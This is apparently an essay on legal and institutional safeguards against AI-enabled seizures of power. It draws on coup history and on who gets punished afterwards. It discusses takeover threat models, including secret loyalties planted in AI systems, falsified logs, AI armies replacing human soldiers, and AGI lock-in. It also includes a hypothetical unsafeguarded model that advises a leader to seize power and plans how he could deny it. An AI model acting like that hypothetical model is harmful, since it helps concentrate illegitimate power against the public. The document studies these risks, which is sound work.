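The coordination model gives precondition rules a purpose even if a leader can break or repeal them. Suppose a statute guarantees that an inspector chosen by the legislature can see the records of who can give orders to the army's AI systems. If the president locks the inspector out, people who disagree about almost everything else can agree that this has happened. Madison expected the executive's attempts to take over other branches' powers to defeat themselves, because the limits on executive power were clear enough for people to notice when it exceeded them.

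The timing of a signal matters as much as its clarity. Davidson and colleagues warn that a coup leader with an AI workforce might be able to replace people who strike or refuse to obey. In the example, the president would then win even if the farmers and workers resisted together, so a signal can help them only while the president still depends on them. If the first obvious breach is the closure of a court, the signal may come too late. The president might lock out the inspector years earlier, when the army still consists mostly of people.

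A leader could avoid sending a clear signal by acting within the law. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, studies actions that comply with democratic rules but that citizens can't all recognise as legitimate. Some citizens protest against such actions and others accept them. Both reactions may be sincere, but each side begins to suspect that the other cares more about its party than about the rules, which makes it harder for them to resist a later, real abuse together. Ingham points out that this gives an aspiring autocrat a reason to look for actions of doubtful legitimacy.

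The lawful repeal of an audit rule could be such an action. Suppose the president persuades the legislature to abolish the inspector's post to save money. The farmers protest, but the workers accept the explanation. The farmers then lower their estimate of the chance that the workers would resist a clear abuse from 80% to 60%. That is below the two-thirds they need, so they would submit even if the president later broke a law that everyone understood.

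Precondition rules should be simple enough for the public to notice a breach. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, legal order requires rules with qualities such as clarity, stability, openness and universality. A duty to maintain "appropriate safeguards" is too vague to unite people who already distrust each other. A training-compute threshold is precise, but few citizens would notice if the government raised it tenfold. People could much more easily unite to defend a ban on giving one person sole command of the army's drones.

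Another problem is that the public can't resist a breach it doesn't know about, such as a chief executive planting a secret loyalty in an AI system or someone skilfully falsifying a log. Public resistance can protect the auditors' right to inspect, but the auditors still have to find the breach themselves.

### Safeguards that one person can't remove

Davidson and colleagues answer the worry that a leader could remove the safeguards by arguing that no leader could remove all of them alone. A government that buys an AI system under a contract can't rewrite the supplier's terms of service by itself. A company's board or a rival agency that has a say in how a system is used has a reason to resist losing it, and may be powerful enough to do so. They also argue that safeguards that barely slow anyone's work are harder to remove on the excuse that they hurt productivity.

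Levinson's account of why some political arrangements last supports part of this. Established arrangements create groups with a stake in keeping them. Homeowners defend tax relief on mortgages, for example, and advocacy groups that have invested in legal expertise defend the authority of independent courts. Similarly, the licensed verifiers in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would have a business to protect, and a legislative office whose staff had learned to inspect AI systems would have that expertise to protect.

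Levinson also suggests why people might fight harder for decision-making bodies than for individual policies. A body makes many decisions, so a group that loses today may win tomorrow, and setting up a replacement would be hard. If this is right, lawmakers should favor rules that give several bodies a continuing role in controlling AI, rather than simple bans on misuse. An agency that needs its own access to a military system every week will object as soon as it loses that access, but nobody may be watching closely enough to defend a ban that rarely comes up.

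Levinson claims only that this reasoning is plausible. Madison hoped that the branches of government would check one another because each would defend its own power. But politicians usually succeed by delivering policies that they or their voters want, which may not require a strong legislature. A member of the president's party could vote to abolish the inspector without losing anything.

Davidson and colleagues' other main reply rests on their view that many potential plotters are opportunists. In their example, a leader consults a superintelligent model that has no safeguards. The model points out that seizing power would best achieve the leader's aims, then devises a plan that would let the leader plausibly deny serious wrongdoing. The leader might never have considered a coup if the model had refused to help.

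Controls can prevent opportunistic seizures of power even if a determined person could remove them. If ten leaders would seize power given an easy opportunity, but only two would spend years dismantling whatever stood in their way, controls that always failed against those two would still prevent eight seizures. Nobody knows the real proportions, though, and the two determined leaders may be the most dangerous.

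Leaders also have a reason to accept controls. As long as nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have an interest in preventing anyone from doing so. Davidson and colleagues hope that a broad agreement reached early would let powerful people keep one another in check, which would build the coordination Weingast describes before anyone needs it. Such an agreement becomes less likely once one company or party is clearly ahead.

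These replies show that few people start out controlling everyone who could enforce a rule, and that a good rule makes it harder to gain that control unnoticed. They don't show that a rule can bind someone who already has that control.

### The objection that restrictions concentrate power

The second group of critics has almost the opposite concern, that these rules could concentrate power. If a government licenses AI developers and restricts access to dangerous models, the licensed companies face less competition and the officials who grant licences gain influence over the most powerful technology in the country. Davidson and colleagues identify exclusive access to decisive capabilities as one of three risk factors, and a licensing system might create that access by law.

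Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in the 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing AI models would concentrate power. Curl and Rozenshtein report that people who work on AI policy are divided over whether centralising or decentralising AI would do more to reduce harm. They note that enforcing restrictions on dangerous capabilities often requires centralised power, that the restrictions can make AI less useful for good purposes, and that their targets look for ways around them. When the United States limited exports of advanced chips, for example, Chinese firms developed models that needed less computing power.

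Curl and Rozenshtein cite the policy researcher Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) on the difficulty and side effects of restriction. They say the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), favour an ex post approach that reduces uncertainty and makes society more resilient. In its simplest form, the alternative to restriction is to let capabilities spread, punish people who misuse them, and help everyone else defend themselves. The programmer Vitalik Buterin compares this to armouring the sheep instead of trying to defang the wolves.

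Curl and Rozenshtein themselves recommend strengthening defences where possible. For example, AI that finds and repairs weaknesses in software could make military systems harder for a plotter to hijack. But they accept that defence is not possible against every danger. Nobody has a good defence against nuclear weapons, so governments have to limit who can obtain them.

These critics can agree that later penalties don't deter a plotter who is sure of winning, but they deny that lawmakers must take that confidence as given. In the earlier model, the penalty deters anyone whose chance of success is below about 62%. A plotter's chance might be 20% if everyone has similar AI, but 80% if restrictions leave the plotter with much better AI than anyone else, in which case the penalty no longer deters them.

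The critics therefore also deny that limiting access makes a seizure less likely, so they oppose both licences and restrictions triggered by capability thresholds. They can accept audit rights, and they have good reason to support the distribution of control. They can also accept some access controls. For example, a rule that requires two people to approve the removal of a model's safeguards restrains the company's executives without stopping a competitor from building a similar model.

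Having only about five frontier labs makes it easier to write one rule that suits them all, and Curl and Rozenshtein agree that a concentrated industry is easier to regulate. But if the cost of a licence keeps a sixth company out, the plotter has fewer rivals to worry about.

### When spreading capability helps

Giving more people powerful AI lowers each plotter's chance of seizing power, but it also increases the number of people who might try. Suppose five people have access to decisive AI, each has a 2% chance of attempting a seizure, and half of all attempts succeed. The expected number of successful seizures is 0.05. If a thousand people had access, each with the same 2% chance of trying, there would be about 20 attempts. Spreading access would then reduce the expected number of successes only if fewer than one attempt in 400 succeeded.

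That could happen if the other 999 can use their own AI to stop the plotter. It is less likely if attack is much easier than defence, since having the same weapon as an attacker doesn't always protect the victim. Even if every attempt failed and the courts survived to punish the plotters, 20 failed coups might kill a great many people, so a country might reasonably prefer fewer attempts.

Curl and Rozenshtein give more general arguments for and against having several developers. One developer may notice a fault that another has missed, and a single company's mistake does less damage. But competition can lead developers to spend less on safety, and regulators find it harder to monitor dozens of companies than a few.

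### Sharing access with several overseers

Davidson and colleagues' proposals suggest a middle course, because access to a dangerous capability can be restricted without being limited to one person. In their view, giving everyone access would include terrorists and foreign enemies, while the risk of a coup is greatest when only one person has access. Barring everyone can still lead to a coup, because someone who gets around the safeguards becomes the only person with access.

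They would therefore share dangerous capabilities with trusted outsiders, such as auditors and representatives of both the executive and the legislature, and have several parties monitor how they are used. How widely to share would depend on the capability:

| Capability | Who would have access | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Usually the public | One person's advantage shrinks if everyone gets good advice |
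| Cyber | At first, people who protect critical systems | They can repair weaknesses before attackers find them |
| Military | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing the work | Wide access would itself be dangerous |
| AI research | The developer's employees and its auditors | They could detect secret loyalties |

The case for sharing AI capabilities widely is strongest for strategy, because a system that is good at planning can help an opposition party or a newspaper work out what a president is doing. If public release would cause too much harm, Davidson and colleagues would still give access to a developer's staff and board, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments.

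Cyber capabilities need a temporary restriction, because a tool that repairs weaknesses can also find ones to exploit. Davidson and colleagues would have several people oversee the repairs, so that nobody could keep an important weakness secret and use it later. They would also exclude a developer's executives from this early group, because an executive who could break into the company's systems would be well placed to plant a secret loyalty.

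Sharing military capabilities means sharing oversight of them. The critics' approach suits these capabilities poorly, because publishing designs for new weapons would help every potential attacker. But leaving them to a few officials would be dangerous too. Davidson and colleagues want both the legislature and the executive to oversee military research, even when the government does it in-house, and they would let private companies pursue research that could enable a coup only under government supervision.

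Shared access may look more equal than it is. A parliamentary committee with the same model as the president but a thousandth of the computing power could check only a few decisions. Spreading access across five agencies would not provide independent oversight if their heads all owed their jobs to the president. Someone must also decide when a capability is safe to release more widely, and the critics would see that authority as another concentration of power.

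The two objections are most serious together. Suppose the law limits the best AI for strategic planning to the government and a group of overseers, and the president then cuts the overseers off. The police still enforce the restriction against everyone else, so the law now protects the president's exclusive access. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by letting companies sell the same capability to anyone if the overseers lose access. That would be reckless for weapons design, but for strategic planning it would give the president a reason not to cut the overseers off.

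## Do people who seize power successfully escape punishment?

The argument that no one could punish a successful seizure of power holds only if the winner controls the courts for as long as the winner cares about. Many people who took power by force have died in office or in comfortable retirement. A few have gone to prison, usually long after the seizure. Whether these exceptions weaken the argument depends on how often and how late punishment comes, and on whether AI would help future winners avoid it.

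### How courts have treated successful coups

Judges who accepted coups often relied on Hans Kelsen, a jurist who helped to draft Austria's 1920 constitution. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, Kelsen argues that a legal rule is valid because the right body made it in the right way, whatever its content. A parking fine is valid because a by-law allows it, the by-law because a statute allows it, and the statute because the constitution does. No higher law makes the constitution valid, so lawyers have to presuppose a "basic norm" that people should obey it. If a revolution succeeds and people generally obey a new constitution, lawyers presuppose a new basic norm. The old law of treason then applies only if the new order keeps it.

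Mahmud (1994), in *Jurisprudence of Successful Treason*, describes how Pakistan's Supreme Court turned this theory into a rule for deciding cases. On 7 October 1958, a few months before an election that threatened the ruling elite, President Iskandar Mirza abolished the constitution, closed the assemblies and declared martial law. Twenty days later the court decided *State v. Dosso*, a group of criminal appeals that depended on rights in the old constitution. It held that a failed attempt to overthrow a constitution is treason, but that a successful revolution is made legal by its success and creates new law, so the old rights no longer existed. The court cited no evidence that Mirza's government was in control. Within about a day of the ruling, General Ayub Khan, whom Mirza had put in charge of martial law, overthrew him.

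The same court rejected *Dosso* in 1972, in a case Asma Jilani brought over her father's detention under martial law. The judges said that Kelsen was describing how legal systems change, not giving courts a rule to apply. They called General Yahya Khan, who had taken power in 1969, a usurper. Justice Yaqub Ali accepted that a usurper with an army might silence the courts for a while, but wanted the state to try him for treason as soon as he lost control of the army. He wrote that "This alone will serve as a deterrent to would be adventurers."

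By then an elected government had already replaced Yahya Khan's, so the judges risked little by condemning him. Even so, nobody tried him for treason. He spent several years under house arrest and died in 1980.

Pakistan's 1973 constitution made it treason to subvert the constitution. The threat of a treason trial didn't stop General Zia-ul-Haq from taking power in July 1977, but it did change how he described the coup. His government was careful to say that it had only suspended parts of the constitution. When the deposed prime minister's wife challenged his detention, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, and within two days the regime removed Chief Justice Yaqub Ali. The remaining judges held that necessity justified the coup and that the regime could even amend the constitution.

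Mahmud surveyed all the known court cases on seizures of power in post-colonial countries and territories with English-style legal systems, thirteen cases from eleven places. With one exception, the courts accepted every usurper who was still in power. A Rhodesian judge wrote that it would be "completely unrealistic" to assume that a court's decision could alter the situation. Nigeria's Supreme Court defied the military government in 1970 but gave in after a rebuke. The rulings leave out judges who resigned or lost their posts, so the survey is better evidence of what usurpers can get from courts than of what most judges thought.

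Courts were more willing to rule against a regime once it had fallen. In July 1974 a group of officers installed Nicos Sampson as president of Cyprus, and he resigned eight days later, after Turkey invaded. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that his government had never been lawful, and another court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Eight days in power is long enough to count as a successful coup under Powell and Thyne's test, so some people whom political scientists count as successful do face ordinary courts soon afterwards.

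Mahmud thinks courts should decline to rule on whether a coup is valid and leave that question to politics. This would leave a usurper without a favourable judgment to rely on if prosecutors ever charged him, though it wouldn't remove him from power.

### Amnesties, pardons and immunities

New rulers can also change the law to protect themselves from punishment. Haberkorn, in *Dictatorship on Trial*, counts thirteen successful coups in Thailand since 1932. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights, a legal aid group, describes an amnesty as the third component of a successful coup there, because the plotters want to avoid prison as well as take power. Some juntas passed an amnesty law, some put an amnesty in a new constitution, and some did both.

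Thailand's junta took power on 22 May 2014 and issued an interim constitution two months later. Its final section gave an amnesty to the junta's members and to anyone who had acted on their orders, according to Business Standard's *Interim Thai charter's details disclosed*. This protected the soldiers who carried out the coup as well as the generals. General Prayut Chan-o-cha, who led the coup, remained prime minister until 2023.

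The popularity of amnesties suggests that coup leaders worry about later courts, since people write an amnesty only if they think there is some chance of a trial. They have some reason to worry, because a later parliament can repeal an amnesty and some courts refuse to recognise one that a government gives its own agents. In 2001 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that two Peruvian amnesty laws had no legal effect. Fujimori's government had passed them in 1995 to protect members of the security forces who had committed serious abuses.

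Leaders can also escape liability without seizing power. President Gerald Ford pardoned Richard Nixon in 1974 before anyone had charged him with a crime. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts. Michigan Public (2025) reports that South Korea's president is immune from prosecution for most crimes, but not for rebellion or treason. Pardons and immunities serve other purposes, but they lower the expected penalty for anyone who can rely on having them.

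### South Korea, 1979–1997

On 12 December 1979, less than two months after the assassination of President Park Chung-hee, troops under Major General Chun Doo-hwan arrested the army's chief of staff. Chun took control of the army with the help of another general, Roh Tae-woo. In May 1980 soldiers killed many people while suppressing a democratic uprising in Kwangju, and Chun became president later that year. In 1987 mass protests forced the government to allow a direct presidential election. Roh won because the opposition vote was split, and he took over from Chun in 1988. Kim Young-sam, a former opposition leader who had merged his party with Roh's, succeeded Roh in 1993.

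Chun and Roh had therefore given up power gradually, and to people they had reason to think would leave them alone. At first this worked, and in 1995 prosecutors declined to bring charges over the events of 1980. *Sentenced to death and prison but ultimately walking free*, a Korean newspaper's history of the case, gives the slogan that summed up the prosecutors' position, "A successful coup cannot be punished." The prosecutors had served under both men. But the country had been electing its presidents freely for eight years, so no dictator was threatening them.

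In October 1995, the public learned that Roh had built up a secret fund of about $650 million while president. In late November, President Kim told his party to draft a special act allowing the state to prosecute Chun and Roh for the coup and the killings. The authorities arrested Chun on 3 December, and the National Assembly passed the act on 21 December.

The main legal obstacle was a 15-year time limit on prosecution. The act excluded the years when Chun and Roh were in office from that limit, on the reasoning that nobody could have prosecuted them then. Critics said this was retroactive punishment. Lee explains in *The Korean Constitutional Court and Kwangju Massacre* that the Constitutional Court upheld the act only narrowly. Five of the nine judges objected to reviving cases in which the time limit had already expired, but striking the law down required six votes.

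Prosecutors charged Chun and Roh over the 1979 takeover with offences that included leading a mutiny and killing superiors (Los Angeles Times, *S. Korea Indicts Ex-Leaders, Including Ailing Chun*). Their lawyers replied that arresting the chief of staff had been necessary to investigate Park's assassination (Los Angeles Times, *2 Ex-Leaders on Trial in S. Korea Deny Sedition*). *Martial Lawlessness* (West, 1997) records that the court convicted both men of insurrection, treason and corruption on 26 August 1996. It sentenced Chun to death and Roh to 22 and a half years in prison. In all, sixteen former generals stood trial (Carnegie Council, *Bringing Justice to an Unjustified Past in Korea*, 1997).

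An appeal court reduced the sentences to life for Chun and 17 years for Roh, and the Supreme Court upheld them in April 1997. That December, President Kim Young-sam pardoned both men. The president-elect, Kim Dae-jung, supported the pardons even though a military court had sentenced him to death under Chun's rule. Chun and Roh stayed free until they died in 2021.

The case proves that a state can punish a successful coup, even after its own prosecutors have said that it can't, but much had to go right. The trial followed a peaceful return to democracy and an unrelated corruption scandal, and it went ahead only because the president changed his mind and the constitutional court fell one vote short of stopping it. Chun was arrested 16 years after the coup and then spent about two years in prison. His conviction did not stop a later president, Yoon Suk Yeol, from declaring martial law in 2024.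 Prosecutors cited Chun's crackdown when they sought the death penalty for Yoon, according to JURIST's *South Korea prosecutors seek death sentence for former president Yoon Suk Yeol* (2026).

### Other rulers who faced trial

General Kenan Evren led Turkey's 1980 coup and was president until 1989. The 1982 constitution barred prosecution of the coup's leaders until voters removed the provision in a 2010 referendum. A court sentenced Evren to life in prison in 2014, when he was 96. He never went to prison, and died in a military hospital the next year while his appeal was pending.

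In Pakistan, the Supreme Court and later parliament validated General Pervez Musharraf's 1999 coup. He later faced a treason charge for suspending the constitution in 2007, not for the coup. A special court sentenced him to death in 2019 while he was in Dubai. Another court annulled the trial weeks later, and the Supreme Court restored the conviction in 2024, after he had died.

Fujimori fared much worse. He fled to Japan in 2000 as his government collapsed, and Chile extradited him to Peru in 2007. Two years later, a court sentenced him to 25 years for killings and kidnappings, including the kidnapping of a journalist by soldiers on the night of the self-coup. He spent about 15 years in custody. That punishment was severe enough to frighten a future plotter, but he had governed for eight years after the self-coup and would probably have avoided most of the sentence if he had stayed in Japan.

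If no one at home can punish a successful usurper, courts in other countries are the obvious alternative, because they don't need the usurper's permission to act. British police arrested Pinochet in London in October 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge. Britain held him for about 17 months before sending him home on health grounds, and he died in 2006 without a conviction. Hissène Habré seized power in Chad in 1982 and lost it in 1990. A special court in Senegal sentenced him to life in prison in 2016, and he died in custody.

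But these courts were trying people for torture and murder, not for seizing power. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try people for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression against another state, but not for taking over their own state. In November 2024 the court's prosecutor requested an arrest warrant for Min Aung Hlaing, who had led Myanmar's 2021 coup, but the request concerned the persecution of the Rohingya minority several years earlier. A 2014 African Union treaty would let an African court try people for unconstitutional changes of government, but too few states have ratified it for it to take effect. If an AI-enabled seizure killed nobody, a foreign court might have no crime to charge.

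Recent coup leaders have mostly avoided punishment so far. Mamady Doumbouya, who took power in Guinea in 2021, and Brice Oligui Nguema, who did so in Gabon in 2023, both won presidential elections in 2025. Paul-Henri Damiba seized power in Burkina Faso in January 2022, but another officer overthrew him eight months later and he fled the country. South Korean police arrested Chun Doo-hwan 16 years after his 1979 coup, so it's too early to say whether any of these men will be punished.

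### How likely and how soon punishment has to be

The earlier formula assumed that a successful plotter never faces a penalty. Let *r* be the chance that a court eventually punishes one. The threat then deters when

*pG* < (1 − *p*)*qS* + *prS*

If a plotter is certain to win, the term for failure disappears and the condition becomes *G* < *rS*. With a prize of 100 and a penalty of 200, *r* has to be above 0.5.

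Late punishment also deters less than prompt punishment. Suppose that plotters discount the future at 5% a year, so that they treat a penalty of 105 next year like one of 100 today. A penalty of 200 then counts as about 92 if it arrives after 16 years, as Chun's did, and about 38 if it arrives after 34 years, as Evren's did. Both are less than the prize, so even certain punishment after either delay wouldn't deter a plotter who was sure of winning. With these numbers, the penalty has to arrive within about 14 years to have any chance of deterring that plotter.

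Later trials can still deter plotters who have doubts. The table gives the chance of success below which the threat deters, assuming as before that the authorities promptly punish 80% of those who fail:

| Chance of punishment after success | Deters below this chance of success, if punishment is prompt | The same, if it takes 16 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 62% |
| 10% | 67% | 64% |
| 25% | 76% | 67% |
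| 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 100% | Always deters | 95% |

If late punishment were certain, it would deter every plotter except those with more than a 95% chance of success. A 10% chance of late punishment would make almost no difference.

The historical value of *r* is probably much nearer 10% than 50%. The Cline Center's register lists 472 successful coups since 1945, so courts would have had to punish the leaders of 236 of them for *r* to reach 50%. Fifty convictions would make it about 11%, and trials like Chun's are rare enough that discussions of them keep citing the same few names. A proper count would be more useful than this guess. It would need to separate convictions for the seizure from convictions for later crimes, because a plotter who expects to kill nobody has less reason to worry about the second kind.

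Even these figures overstate the deterrent, because they are calculated as if the convicted ruler serves the full penalty. If Chun's two years in prison were a tenth as bad for him as a full life sentence, the penalty would fall from 200 to 20, and the delay would reduce it to about 9.

Rulers also suffer punishments that no court imposes. Samuel Doe took power in Liberia in 1980, in a coup that killed the president, and rebels tortured and killed Doe ten years later. Fear of such an end can deter people. But these punishments come through civil wars and further coups, which no legislature would want to rely on.

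### Whether the threat of trial keeps rulers in office

A higher *r* may deter some plotters, but it also gives those who win a reason never to give up power. Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go*, tested this by comparing the exile rates of leaders who had presided over mass atrocities with those of other leaders, before and after 1998, when Pinochet was arrested and the treaty creating the ICC was adopted. Before 1998, the two groups went into exile at almost the same rate. Since then, leaders responsible for atrocities have been about six times less likely to do so than other leaders.

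Idi Amin of Uganda was able to retire to Saudi Arabia, and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines to Hawaii. *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Krcmaric 2018) contrasts them with Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who fought until rebels killed him in 2011. Comparing brutal leaders with other leaders rules out explanations that would affect both groups equally, such as a general decline in countries willing to host exiles, but it can't rule out other changes in the late 1990s that made life harder for brutal leaders in particular.

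Krcmaric calls this a dilemma because the same threat of punishment that keeps guilty leaders fighting should also discourage others from committing atrocities. Exile becomes unsafe only for leaders who have committed them. The threat is a weaker deterrent to seizing power because international courts don't punish the seizure itself, so a usurper who has killed nobody can still retire abroad.

Escribà-Folch and Wright (2015), in *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival*, found that personalist dictatorships, where one leader dominates the party and the army, were less likely to become democracies when their neighbours put human rights abusers on trial. Dictators don't usually allow such trials at home, but they may learn from trials next door what happens to rulers who step down. Other dictatorships showed no such effect, probably because a strong party or army can protect its former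 leaders after a transition, as the Korean establishment protected Chun for several years. A personalist ruler has no such protector.

*Do Human Rights Prosecutions Deter Dictators From Leaving Power* (2011), an earlier version of the study, found no link between trials in neighbouring countries and one dictatorship replacing another. That fits the study's explanation, because courts usually punish former dictators after a country becomes democratic. The explanation is also worrying when applied to AI-enabled seizures, because a ruler who depends on obedient machines instead of a party or an officer corps is an extreme case of a personalist ruler, and has the most to lose by allowing an election.

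Prosecuting officials might still be good for democracy on balance. Lopez and Dancy (2026), using the most extensive global dataset of human rights prosecutions of officials in domestic courts, found a paradoxical mix of effects, some positive. But the incentive to stay in power to avoid trial limits how far lawmakers can raise *r*. Suppose courts try half of all rulers who step down and none who stay until they die. Then *r* would be 0.5 if every ruler eventually stepped down, but 0.1 if fear of a trial persuaded four-fifths of them to stay.

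### Whether AI could make a ruler's control permanent

Every ruler in these cases who went on trial had first lost control of the state. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that past regimes have ended through foreign intervention, ageing and death, internal rebellion, and technological or social changes that favour new values. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can, could remove these threats. An institution run by AGI could store its goals digitally, correct copying errors and keep backups in many places. It could also staff itself with systems whose loyalty it had verified. They think such an institution could last for millions of years.

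The argument from missing punishers only requires the regime to last for roughly the rest of the plotter's life. If a plotter is 50, an AI system that keeps them in power for 40 years removes almost all chance of punishment, so the regime's collapse a century later would not affect deterrence.

Past cases suggest that AI would first remove the threats of protest and rebellion. Protesters forced Chun's government to allow an election in 1987, partly because using the army against them again would have been so risky. A government with obedient AI police might have refused. Habré fell to a rebellion, and an AI army could make rebellion much harder too. A ruler would still die eventually, though death also ends the threat of punishment. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even death might not limit a ruler's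 time in power if AI leads to digital minds that don't age.

Foreign intervention is harder to rule out. Turkey's invasion ended Sampson's presidency in eight days, and Yahya Khan lost power after Pakistan's defeat by India. In their strongest claim about stability, Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military power supports the institution. Someone who seized a single country would still have to deal with other states, some with equally good AI. Outsiders would find it much harder to reverse a seizure in the country with the most advanced AI.

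Lock-in is still only a plausible argument. Holden Karnofsky, who takes it seriously, listed it among the weakest points in his case that this could be the most important century in history, and in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues later supplied much more detail, but they wrote about what would be technically possible, not how likely a real ruler would be to achieve it.

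Permanent rule would be less likely if nobody could reliably verify an AI system's loyalty. A dictator who bought an army of AI systems would then find it as hard as any public auditor to rule out a secret loyalty to someone else. Checking the training data would help, but the dictator would have to trust whoever did it. Permanent rule would also be less likely if AI systems' goals tended to drift as their owners updated them, or if the systems still needed imported chips and skilled human engineers who could refuse to work.

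The most direct test of whether AI makes punishment less likely would be to compare governments that have automated much of their policing and armed forces with those that haven't. If both groups lost power at similar rates, and their leaders were tried about as often, AI would not have made punishment less likely. No ruler has yet automated an army to that extent, so the comparison is years away. Until then, plotters have to guess their chances, and someone who believes that loyal AI will keep them in office for life will treat *r* as zero. The threat of a trial won't deter them, even if they would in fact be tried.

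## Does fear of punishment stop the people a seizure depends on?

A ruler who expects AI to keep him in office for life has little reason to fear a trial. But the captain he orders to block the doors of parliament gains little if the seizure succeeds, may go to prison if it fails, and has to decide before anyone knows the outcome. So liability might deter the helpers even when it can't deter the leader, and a leader whose helpers refuse will probably fail.

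### Soldiers back the side they expect to win

For his book *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed officers who had been through coups. According to a review in War on the Rocks, most said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they supported. They chose the side more likely to win, out of self-interest and a sense of responsibility for their soldiers.

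Singh also argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer mainly wants to end up on the same side as the others. Singh used a database of all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 to test two other common explanations, which treat a coup as a battle won by the stronger force or as an election won by the more popular side. Neither fitted well. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that officers on the ground can't easily tell whether a coup is going to succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Plotters exploit this by bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined, which Singh calls "making a fact". A review in Australian Outlook notes that higher-ranking plotters succeed more often.

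In a game like this, a small fear can change the result. Suppose a country has ten battalions, and two of them start a coup. The commander of the third will join once he sees two battalions taking part, the fourth once he sees three, and so on, so all ten end up in the coup. Now suppose the threat of prosecution makes the third commander slightly more cautious, and he waits for three. No other commander will join when only two battalions are taking part, so the coup stops there. Real armies are rarely this finely balanced, but a threat can stop a coup without frightening everyone.

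The plotters can make threats too. Suppose an officer values joining a successful coup at 10, joining a failed one at −30, staying out of a failed one at 0, and staying out of a successful one at −20, because the winners would purge him. He joins if he thinks the coup is more than 50% likely to succeed. Doubling the penalty for joining a failed coup raises that threshold to 67%. But if the plotters are brutal enough to lower the −20 to −50, it falls back to 50%. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) models coups in more detail and concludes that a reputation for savagery helps plotters only up to a point, beyond which officers won't join a junta that might purge them next.

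No legal penalty deters an officer who is certain that the coup will succeed, so liability has the same weakness against helpers as against leaders. But helpers are usually less certain, and a vote in parliament in the first few hours can make them even less certain.

### What the success rate reveals

About half of coup attempts succeed. Powell and Thyne's dataset lists 491 attempts between 1950 and 2023, of which 245 succeeded, according to *coups and regimes*. *Political Fragility* (Aya and Tucker, 2026) uses the same data for 1970 to 2023 and reports 148 successes in 308 attempts, or 48%.

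More recent cases barely change the rate. Late in 2025, soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau but failed in Benin (allAfrica, *Coup Contagion?*). In August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's junta for several hours and lost. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) calls this the most significant challenge to the regime since it took power. Adding these four cases gives 247 successes in 495 attempts, still 49.9%. This is only a rough update, since Powell and Thyne expect to revise their data substantially in the next release.

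Capozza explains that the figure stays near one-half because plotters choose when to act, and they act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. The success rate therefore measures how much risk plotters will accept for the prize, and is weak evidence about the governments they attack. *coups and regimes* makes a similar argument. It assumes that the gain from winning and the loss from failing are roughly equal, so a coup is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 50%.

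If Capozza is right, we can't tell from the success rate of coups whether fear of prosecution restrains helpers. If helpers were more reluctant, plotters would wait for better odds, so there would be fewer coups, but those that went ahead might succeed just as often. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026), which uses the Cline Center's data, finds that the rate has stayed fairly stable over time. What helpers did when they received an unlawful order is more useful evidence.

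### South Korea's night of martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, and other troops went to the National Election Commission. South Korea's constitution lets the Assembly end martial law by a majority vote, so Yoon needed the soldiers to stop its members from voting. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) describes lawmakers breaking through the blockade. All 190 who reached the chamber voted to lift martial law, and the troops soon withdrew.

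Some commanders had held back before the vote. Three days later, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the army's special forces, said in an interview that he had received an order to drag lawmakers out of the chamber. He thought the order was clearly unlawful and that the soldiers who carried it out would be legally responsible. So he didn't pass it on, although he knew this was disobedience. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he received a similar order and told the troops following his own to wait before crossing a bridge on the way to the Assembly.

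Lawyers also played a part. An officer of the Defense Counterintelligence Command, whose orders included seizing the election commission's computer servers, told parliament that he had consulted seven military lawyers, all of whom objected, and that he told his teams not to enter the building. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively.

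A later episode is closer to an experiment, because many of the same people faced the same choice twice in two weeks and behaved differently the second time. On 3 January 2025, investigators tried to arrest Yoon, whom the Assembly had impeached, and his security guards blocked them for more than five hours. The investigators then warned the guards that anyone who obstructed a second attempt could face prosecution and lose their pension, but that nobody would suffer for disobeying an unlawful order. On 15 January most of the guards stood aside. However, the warning wasn't the only change. The police sent about 3,000 officers the second time, and the head of the guards had resigned in between.

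By December 2026, the courts had punished both the leader and his helpers. In September, a Seoul court sentenced five commanders for sending troops to the Assembly and the election commission and for organising teams to arrest politicians (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). On 4 December, an appeal court shortened the sentences in a related case, in which Yoon was accused of sending drones over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and so create a pretext for martial law (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026).

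| Defendant | Case | Sentence | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol, president | Leading an insurrection | Life | Under appeal in September 2026 |
| Yoon Suk Yeol | Bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the proclamation, resisting arrest | 7 years | Final, July 2026 |
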